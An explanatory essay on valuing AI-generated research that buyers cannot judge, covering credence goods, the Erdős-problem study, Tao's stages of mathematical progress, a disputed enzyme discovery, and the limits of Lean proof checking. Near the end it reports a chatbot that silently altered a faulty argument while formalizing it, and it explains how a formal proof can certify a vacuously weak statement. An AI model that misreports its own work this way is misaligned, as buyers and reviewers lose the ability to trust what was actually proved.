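# Measuring the value of AI research when its user cannot judge it, and the cost of computing without progress

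## Research bought by people who cannot judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, analyze data, predict which drug might act on which disease, and write papers, work that scientists and mathematicians used to do alone. A research output is anything an AI system delivers as a contribution to knowledge. Many of the companies, governments, universities and charities that pay for research outputs lack the training to tell a sound one from a wrong one that reads just as well. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Much of AI research fits that description, which makes its value hard to measure.

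AI can do research. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reviews the year's results in mathematics month by month. In January 2026 they were mostly proofs of minor open problems. In May an internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the prime numbers. He had found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it as some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the same kinds of system also produce wrong work. Liu warns that an AI system "writes just as fluently when it is wrong", and a reader outside the field will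 struggle to notice the errors.

### A charity with 40 hypotheses

A hypothetical small charity represents patients with a rare disease that has no good treatment. It spends $50,000 on AI runs that look for existing drugs that might help, and receives 40 hypotheses at an average price of $1,250. Each is a document of a few pages that names a drug, explains how it could act on the disease, cites papers and proposes a trial. One hypothesis could be worth more than everything the charity has ever spent, or all 40 could be wrong. The trustees are patients, parents and an accountant, and none of them can tell which, if any, are sound.

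Every Cure, an American nonprofit that looks for new uses of approved drugs, does the same thing on a far larger scale and with doctors on its staff. Its AI platform scores all drugs against all diseases, some 75 million pairs, and can generate tens of millions of predictions in less than a day. Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the organization had assessed about 8,000 pairs, roughly one in 9,400. It carried out 99 medical reviews and 16 deeper ones, its Scientific Advisory Council endorsed 11 pairs, and 9 programs are active. The AI makes predictions far faster than the medical team can review them. The team reviews more than 1,000 possibilities a month, and at 1,000 a month, all 75 million would take over 6,000 years. These figures are an imperfect test of the AI's predictions, since Every Cure also takes ideas from doctors and patients, and an endorsement usually leads to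 more testing rather than settling whether a drug works.

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that an abundance of hypotheses may hinder science if reliable checking does not keep pace. Cory-Wright, one of the co-authors, argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI has made ideas easy to generate, while laboratory experiments, clinical trials and expert review remain slow and expensive. Although this is an argument rather than a measurement, Every Cure's numbers fit it well.

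### How computing turns into a document

In physical terms, the charity bought computing. An AI research system is built around a language model, a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Liu's example splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's skill comes from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which developers use examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections.

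A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. Liu calls this software the harness. When the model's text contains a request in a fixed format, say for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent can work for hours by repeating these steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its surroundings.

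Rethlas, an open-source system for mathematics that Liu and collaborators work on, illustrates a research run. The user supplies a statement to prove. An author agent tries small examples, looks for counterexamples, searches the literature and writes a candidate proof as a paper-like file of lemmas ending with the main theorem. A referee agent, which is given only that file and its references, returns a list of errors and gaps. The author agent revises the file and resubmits it until the referee agent reports no critical errors and no gaps. The whole process took 44 minutes on a question about algebraic groups and almost five hours on a problem in combinatorics. Two more elaborate systems from the same circle of researchers ran for 20 hours and for about five days on other problems. A search for drug hypotheses can follow the same pattern, with medical papers and databases in place of theorems.

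Compute is the computing work a task uses, measured in arithmetic operations, tokens, machine hours or money. If the charity paid an average of $10 per million tokens (an invented price), its $50,000 bought 5 billion tokens, or 125 million for each hypothesis. Nobody at the charity will see most of that text, which consists of searches, drafts and abandoned ideas. Agents use far more tokens than a single question to a chatbot. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) links the spread of agents to the growth of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. OpenRouter's weekly volume for all uses, including research, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

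The finished document often appears first as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before peer review. In peer review, a journal asks specialists to read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. A preprint can appear almost immediately. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), an economics paper on competition between AI providers, went online one day after its submission, with a notice that this version had not yet been peer-reviewed. The charity's 40 documents have not appeared even as preprints.

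### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted product qualities by when a buyer can discover them. His later paper *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality, which the buyer learns by eating it. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Their definition, quoted in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023), covers qualities that are worthwhile but "cannot be evaluated in normal use" and take additional, costly information to judge. Darby and Karni's example is the removal of an appendix, which has the claimed benefit only if the organ was diseased, and the patient cannot tell whether it was.

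A tin of tuna can have all three kinds of quality. The shopper sees its size before buying it, learns its taste by eating it, and never learns whether the fishing crew harmed dolphins.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence good" for two different situations. In the first, a car owner does not know which repair the car needs, but notices afterwards whether it runs. In the second, a shopper knows she wants organic vegetables, but cannot tell even after eating them whether she got them. Dulleck and colleagues study the first situation, but the charity is in the second, because its trustees know they want a drug that works and cannot tell whether a given document describes one. Trying the drug on one patient would not show whether it works, because a patient who improves might have improved anyway.

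Some research outputs are not credence goods. If an AI system reports that 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013, anyone with a calculator can confirm it. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take an enormous amount of computing, but a computer can multiply the factors back together in a moment. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest size for which nobody had managed to find one. It is a grid of 668 rows, each with 668 entries of +1 or −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A short program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, and a buyer who knows no mathematics can hire any programmer to write it. In Nelson's terms, correctness here is a search quality, because the buyer can establish it on delivery. Other outputs are closer to experience goods. A company that buys a forecast of next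 month's electricity demand will know how good it was once that month is over.

A buyer can be certain that a result such as a factored number or a matrix is correct and still have to take its importance on trust. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) notes that a computer can rigorously verify a theorem once somebody has stated it precisely enough, but that "useful" and "novel" are fuzzy and subjective.

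With most other outputs, a layperson cannot tell whether the result is correct, and a mistake that Liu reports in one of Rethlas's proofs illustrates how hard it is to tell. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas requires its agent to quote in full every outside result it cites, so the agent avoided the book and cited a theorem from a survey of it. The survey's theorem concerns the right subject, and its proof refers to the theorem in the book, but its statement does not contain the assertion that the argument needed. A layperson who looked up the citation would have found a real theorem under the right number and been reassured. The final conclusion was still correct, but the layperson could not have known that either.

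The qualities that buyers can see are the less important ones. *AI as a Credence Good* lists price, speed and interface quality as usually observable, but says users often observe reliability and the eventual cost of errors only imperfectly, even after use. Expertise helps buyers judge quality, but not always enough. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) compares editors, hiring committees and grant panels to the buyers in George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, where the seller knows which cars are bad and the buyer does not. If authors do not disclose their use of AI, a panel cannot distinguish a skilled researcher from a skilled user of AI. This problem concerns who deserves credit more than whether the research is true, but it shows that professional buyers can also lack the information they need.

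In one respect, the comparison with garages and clinics understates the problem of buying AI research. The standard theory assumes an expert seller who can diagnose what the customer needs and may exploit that knowledge by doing too little, doing too much, or billing for work that never happened. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field evidence of such conduct among dentists, mechanics and taxi drivers. But the company that sold the charity its 40 hypotheses probably does not know which of them are right. A perfectly honest mechanic would solve the car owner's problem, but even if the AI company honestly told the trustees what its system did and how often its earlier hypotheses held up, somebody would still have to test the drugs.

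### Who pays, produces, checks and benefits

When a car needs a simple repair, the owner pays for the work, benefits from it and roughly checks it by driving away. In AI research, these roles tend to fall to different people, who may never meet.

| Role | Garage repair | The invented charity | Every Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The car owner | Donors, through the charity | Donors and the US government |
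| Who produces | The mechanic | The AI company's agents | The AI platform, along with doctors and patients who send in ideas |
| Who checks | The car owner, in part | Nobody yet | Staff doctors and the advisory council, then laboratories and clinical trials |
| Who benefits | The car owner | Patients, if a drug works | Patients, if a drug works |

The charity put its whole budget into production, whereas Every Cure's public funding has shifted from production to testing. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, first supported the platform, and its *MATRIX* page describes a first phase devoted to the scoring system. According to RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026), the agency will now spend up to $76 million over three years to take the candidates into preclinical and clinical testing. A buyer who budgets only for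 AI runs leaves out testing, which may well cost more.

Sometimes a producer releases research before checking all of it, and outsiders bear part of the cost of determining its value. According to Liu, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model in October 2026, when about half of them were unverified. Within days the company had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's collaborators ran their own checking agent on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in all of them.

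The charity's trustees need to know whether any of the 40 hypotheses is sound, meaning that the drug does what the document claims. They also need to know what each sound hypothesis cost with the failures included, which the first answer alone does not tell them. If 2 of the 40 are sound, each cost $25,000 rather than $1,250, not counting the cost of finding out which two they are. If none is sound, the charity has spent $50,000 and cannot calculate a cost per success.

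They also need to know whom the work helped. A true hypothesis can fail to help any patients, because doctors already prescribe the drug or because nobody will pay for it. Every Cure uses the category "Unsung Heroes" for drugs that have evidence that they work but that market failures have kept out of wide use. The remaining work for these drugs is to reach doctors, insurers and patients.

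## What makes a result a genuine advance

A research result can be entirely true and still disappoint the person who paid for it. Six properties matter, and a result can have some without the others. It is correct if what it states is true, whether or not anyone has checked. It answers the intended question if it settles what the person wanted to know, which may differ from what they literally asked. It is new if nobody could have found it in the public record. It is understood if some people can explain why it is true, taken up if other researchers build on it, and useful if it benefits somebody outside research.

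A genuine advance is a result that is correct, answers the intended question and was not known before. How much it is worth depends partly on whether people understand it, adopt it or find a use for it, which can take decades to become clear. One of the charity's 40 hypotheses would be a genuine advance if the drug helps against the disease, the patients it helps have the form that the charity exists for, and no doctor had already published the idea.

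Each case in the table below has one property and lacks the next. Four of the five come from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind project on Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. The Jacobian case comes from *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who wants colleagues to stop using AI.

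| Has this property | Lacks this one | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the intended question | An AI proof that solved Erdős problem 75 as printed, when the printed version had left out a condition |
| Answers the intended question | New | An AI solution to Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test |
| New | Understood | The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is easy to verify by hand, though it is much harder to see where it came from |
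| Understood | Taken up | A passing remark in a 1981 paper that answered Erdős problem 1089, which a public database still listed as open in December 2025 |
| Taken up | Useful | An AI solution to Erdős problem 1051, which mathematicians extended into a research paper of mild interest to specialists |

A result can acquire these properties in a different order from the table's. A drug can cure patients before anyone knows how it works, and an engineer can use a Hadamard matrix without knowing how it was found.

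### The 700 Erdős problems

Erdős left many conjectures, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. When Feng and colleagues wrote, it listed 1,179 problems, 41% of them solved. "Open" on this site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

Between December 2 and 9, 2025, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's verifier, a component that checks draft proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then narrowed these to 27, working quickly and accepting that some of their judgments would be rough. Specialists vetted the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might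 not be new.

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 were valid but mathematically meaningless, and many were trivial. Misreading the question therefore made 79% of the technically correct answers meaningless, a larger share than the 68.5% of graded answers that failed because of mathematical errors.

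The first version of the paper sorted the 13 into five that seemed new, three for which Aletheia found its own proof and the team later found an older one, and five for which Aletheia pointed to a published solution. The current version, dated February 5, 2026, counts only four that seem new. The team's experts judged that none of the original five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

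Many of the 50 meaningless answers came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, and it would interpret words such as "convolution" in a legitimate sense that Erdős did not intend. In other cases the published problem was wrong.

Feng and colleagues document Problem 75 most fully. It concerns networks of points in which lines join some of the pairs. The points must be colored so that no line joins two points of the same color. The problem is to find a network that needs uncountably many colors, but in which every large finite piece contains a big set of points with no lines between them. (For a piece with n points, "big" means more than n^(1−ε), for any positive ε.) Aletheia used a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which supplies networks that need uncountably many colors but whose finite pieces need very few. With the settings Aletheia chose, a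 piece with a million points needs at most seven colors. At least 142,858 of those points must then share a color, and no line joins any two of them.

The proof was correct and the problem was not trivial. But when the team consulted outside experts, it learned that Erdős had intended a different problem. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording of a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem, though he had stated it correctly in two other papers. For a stronger version of the problem, Feng and colleagues explain, the missing condition is that the network has only as many points as the colors it needs, which is the smallest uncountable infinity. Another of Google's models had solved this stronger version, also without the missing condition. The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors, and could not tell from the logs whether the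 model had rediscovered it or copied it.

### Why the library took longer than the proofs

The team spent the most time and effort checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. Easy solutions are difficult to find in the literature because nobody advertises them. The 1981 paper that settled problem 1089 did so in passing, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. At one stage the team counted nine solutions as new. That number fell because the team and then outside experts found earlier work, not because of mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

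They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument it absorbed in training without citing a source. They read Aletheia's logs for the three rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had taken any of the proofs directly from an older paper. The logs cannot rule out that it absorbed the ideas in training.

A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, would not have removed these difficulties. Feng and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on Lean. Only a tiny part of the research literature exists in that language, so an AI system that must work in it has fewer known theorems to draw on. And a formal proof establishes only the formal statement, so an expert must still decide whether that statement matches what Erdős meant. Checking a proof also does not show whether someone published the result in 1981.

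Some Lean users thought this understated what their tool could do. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion thread, Joseph Myers wrote that formalization could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, though it would help less in deciding whether the results were interesting. Myers is right, and formalization could have saved experts a lot of time. Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in the same thread that he had pushed for having AI translate the proofs into Lean, but the team refused because checking that the translated statements matched the originals would take too much effort. Formalized mathematics has since become less scarce. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.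 Ensuring that formal statements match the original mathematics is still a problem.

How serious that problem is depends on who wrote the question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for settling the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, published an official formulation with lettered alternatives. When OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to unbounded speed in a finite time, they could state in their manuscript that they had settled alternatives C and D. Erdős, however, often relied on assumptions he never wrote down, as Ralf Stephan remarked in the Lean users' thread.

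### Thirteen in 700 is not a success rate

Jiang and colleagues object to treating 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, as the rate at which Aletheia solves open problems. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature as well as new proofs, and the 700 are problems that a database labeled "open" but that nobody had independently confirmed to be open. Counting only the four solutions that seem new would not give the correct rate either, because the 700 would still include problems that somebody had already solved, for which no new solution was possible.

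A success rate needs questions that someone has confirmed are well posed and have no public answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes close to this by using research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In the third batch, released in October 2026, five AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine by the organizers' standard, which allows minor, easily corrected errors. Ten problems is a small sample, and the score measures correctness on clear questions rather than novelty, since the contributors already knew the answers. Still, the result shows how dated Aletheia's 137 flawed answers have become as a guide to what AI can prove. Its 50 meaningless answers are less dated, because First Proof's contributors had made sure the questions were clear before the systems started.

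### Tao's five stages

Once AI systems can solve many problems, mathematicians have to decide what they wanted the solutions for. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao sets aside how capable AI will become and tries to state the goal. He starts with the obvious version, "solve as many unsolved problems as possible", and finds that it needs four additions.

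The first addition is to verify the solutions, since otherwise the easiest way to meet the goal is to produce wrong ones. Mathematicians with public email addresses have long and regularly received supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Unverified solutions are easy to count. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. Among papers in which AI had made a substantive contribution, the model found 717 entries for named open problems and labeled 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. These labels relied on the papers' own claims, and nobody checked the proofs for the count.

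A proof can be verified even if nobody can follow it, so Tao adds that mathematicians must be able to explain it. The Erdős database already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some submitters say they are not qualified to judge them. Tao finds that AI-written proofs tend to dwell on trivialities and hurry through the novel part. They can also be too smooth. A human author usually leaves traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help the reader see where to slow down. In the third batch of First Proof, ProofCouncil solved nine problems but received full marks for exposition on only four.

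The authors cannot make the remaining additions themselves. Other mathematicians have to digest the result, which means accepting it and working it into their own research. Eventually the result becomes part of the field's standard theory, and textbooks present it in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and also the most valuable, because many applications become feasible only after it.

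The full sequence is therefore to solve, verify, explain, digest and absorb. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others, so the number of solved problems was a good enough measure of all of them. Tao expects AI to break that link, partly through Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target). Proofs would then pile up at every stage, waiting for someone to check them, write them up, referee them or fit them into a theory.

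Tao's chain has no separate stage for checking whether a proof answers the intended question or whether it is new, although he does urge authors to credit earlier work. The Erdős study suggests that each check should be its own stage, because together they eliminated most of the answers that had passed verification.

### Does a proof need an explanation?

Tao also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He draws on a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

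One can reply that a truth has value once somebody has checked it, even if nobody understands it. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map that has an inverse near every point also has an inverse overall. An explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which Claude helped to find, refuted the conjecture in July 2026. Anyone still trying to prove it in three dimensions could stop that day, without waiting to learn where the counterexample came from. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. A person reading its 17 million lines of Lean at one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and those theorems no longer depended on an assumption once the proof passed its checks.

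People disagree because they want different things from a theorem. Someone who uses it to justify an algorithm or complete another proof needs the statement and good grounds for believing it. Someone who wants to prove the next theorem needs to understand why this one is true, and a proof without an explanation offers little help. Even the first kind of user has to understand the statement, though. In the Erdős study, 50 of the 63 correct answers were worthless because of what they stated, and a better understanding of the proofs would not have changed that. Tao's rule seems sensible as a standard for what journals should publish and who should get credit, but it is too strict as a test of whether there has been an advance.

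Weinreich makes the opposite objection, that the rule is too lenient. He argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, and that reading or digesting an AI's proof is no substitute. He points out that Tao's blog post explaining the Jacobian counterexample reports, by Tao's own account, thoughts that AI generated. He compares the human's role to that of a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but neither result is evidence of skill. This is a good argument about what the novice deserves credit for, but it has less force for readers of Tao's post, who can learn why the counterexample works no matter who thought of it first.

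### An enzyme system with no known function

In biology, it can be hard even to say what someone claims to have found. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, as an unusual repeating pattern in the DNA of certain bacteria. The agents found another such pattern in viruses that infect bacteria.

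Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents spent 21 hours studying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20 was a system Anthropic named ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

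Whether the claim is correct depends on how broadly it is read. The repeats sit beside the gene, as anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm. In their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's scientists add that the repeats appear as separate RNA units when the virus infects Staphylococcus bacteria, so they probably have a function. But the team has "not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active", according to a passage of the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Nobody knows what ART does for the virus, and no experiment has shown that it edits genes. The test of answering the intended question hardly applies here, because the agents had only a broad instruction and judged for themselves what looked interesting.

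The novelty of the find is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team has studied the same enzymes for four years and has known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, October 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part in the search than Anthropic suggests. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems", which could refer to the enzymes rather than the repeats. Anthropic answered that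 it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them.

If "new" means absent from the public record, the repeats count as new for now, because nobody has produced an earlier publication. A laboratory that wants to work on ART could not have used a draft in Mestre's private account, so Anthropic's report gave it information it could use, even if Mestre was first. The draft matters a great deal to who deserves the credit, but outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's work.

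On this evidence, the narrow claim that these repeats and a partner gene accompany a known enzyme is probably a small genuine advance. The larger claim that Claude discovered a new molecular machine still lacks the experiments needed to make it a genuine advance. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it is not yet clear what use, if any, the work has in biotechnology.

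Anthropic's announcement compares ART with three natural oddities that became important tools: CRISPR, enzymes that cut DNA at specific places, and a heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that made it possible to copy DNA in bulk. All three are successes chosen with hindsight. To judge ART's chances, we would also need to know how many of the odd patterns biologists have noticed in DNA never led to anything.

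## What different checks can establish

Finding out what ART does requires a laboratory, but many other claims are easier to test. A check is any procedure by which a person, a program or another AI passes or fails a research output. Different claims need different checks, and a pass can mislead a buyer who does not know what the check covered.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish three things in every check. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it cannot show that the artefact matches the claim. If an AI agent ran a flawless statistical test on the wrong group of patients, the verdict would be correct, but the charity's trustees would learn nothing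 from it about their disease.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Usual time | Can a non-expert rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the intended one | Seconds to a day, once the formal proof exists | Yes, if experts have vetted the statement |
| Direct recomputation | This number or object has the stated property | Any more general claim | Seconds to hours | Yes, with a hired programmer |
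| Rerunning code and data | The same files give the same outputs | Whether the method is sound and the paper describes it correctly | Hours to days | Only in part |
| Independent replication | The result does not hang on one team's data or code | Mistakes that both teams share | Months | Yes, if the second team is truly independent |
| Laboratory test | The effect occurs, or the material exists, under the test's conditions | Whether the same holds outside the laboratory | Weeks to years | Only with a specialist to read the results |
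| Clinical trial | Patients in the trial did better with the treatment than without it | Rare harms, later effects, other kinds of patient | Years | Largely, if the trial was big enough and well run |

The rows run roughly from the least to the most expensive check. They aren't ranked by strength, because the checks answer different questions. Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, which no clinical trial could do, but it can't show that a drug works.

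### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary mathematical proof skips because any expert could fill them in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

An author writes a statement in Lean and then a series of commands, such as one that splits the problem into cases. Lean expands the commands into a proof object that contains every step. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows one of the permitted rules, regardless of how the proof was found. As long as the kernel works, a confused AI cannot get a false theorem accepted.

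New proofs can build on Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. One recent checker can recheck the whole library in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator.

Writing formal proofs used to be the laborious part. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. AI has greatly reduced this work. With its help, the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and produced 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

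Someone who accepts a Lean proof still has to trust the axioms, the checker, the definitions and the statement. The axioms are the easiest to inspect. Mathematicians regard Lean's three standard axioms as harmless, but an author can add others and so assume what needs to be proved. An author can also write "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof through with a warning. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any placeholders in earlier lemmas. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for code that may be meant to trick the user, and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

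The checker is software and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous guess about a simple rule for turning one whole number into the next. The argument, which he had produced with AI assistance, was invalid. It exploited a bug in the kernel that let Lean accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A second, independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

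Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system called Isabelle, concluded that second checkers bring too little benefit for the effort they take. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The details of the Collatz case weaken his argument. The two programs failed because of unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in their program. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda, and a current copy should have rejected the proof.

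Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory contains none. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that runs it, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into a second programming language. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Someone who uses several current checkers has little reason to worry about the checking itself.

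### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The statement being proved is a bigger worry. In an invented example, a buyer pays an AI company for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first line below is the main part of a correct formal statement, slightly simplified. The second is what the AI wrote.

```
∃ p q, Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ p + q = n
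∃ p q, Prime p ∧ Prime q → p + q = n
```

The lines differ by one symbol. The first requires two primes that add up to n, while the second requires two numbers that add up to n *if* they are both prime. The second can be proved by choosing p = 4 and q = 4 for every n. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" condition is never met, so the requirement always holds. Lean would accept this proof with no placeholders and no unusual axioms, but the buyer would learn nothing about primes from it.

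A mistake that makes a formal statement false is less dangerous, because it comes to light when someone tries to prove the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and Lean's kernel will reject any proof of it. Proof checking doesn't expose a mistake that makes a statement too weak, because that only makes the proof easier.

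A Lean expert would spot either slip at a glance. Long definitions are harder to check. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. Some of Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. For example, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers equals 0 in Lean, so an object that does not exist can look as if it does.

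In about 38 of the 290 Lean files that accompanied OpenAI's October manuscripts, nobody tried to state the main result. A non-expert who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" should therefore ask which theorem the code proves.

Even when a Lean theorem faithfully states a paper's claim, proving it in Lean does not show that the paper's written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where the paper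 bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives and the closest Lean theorem needs five.

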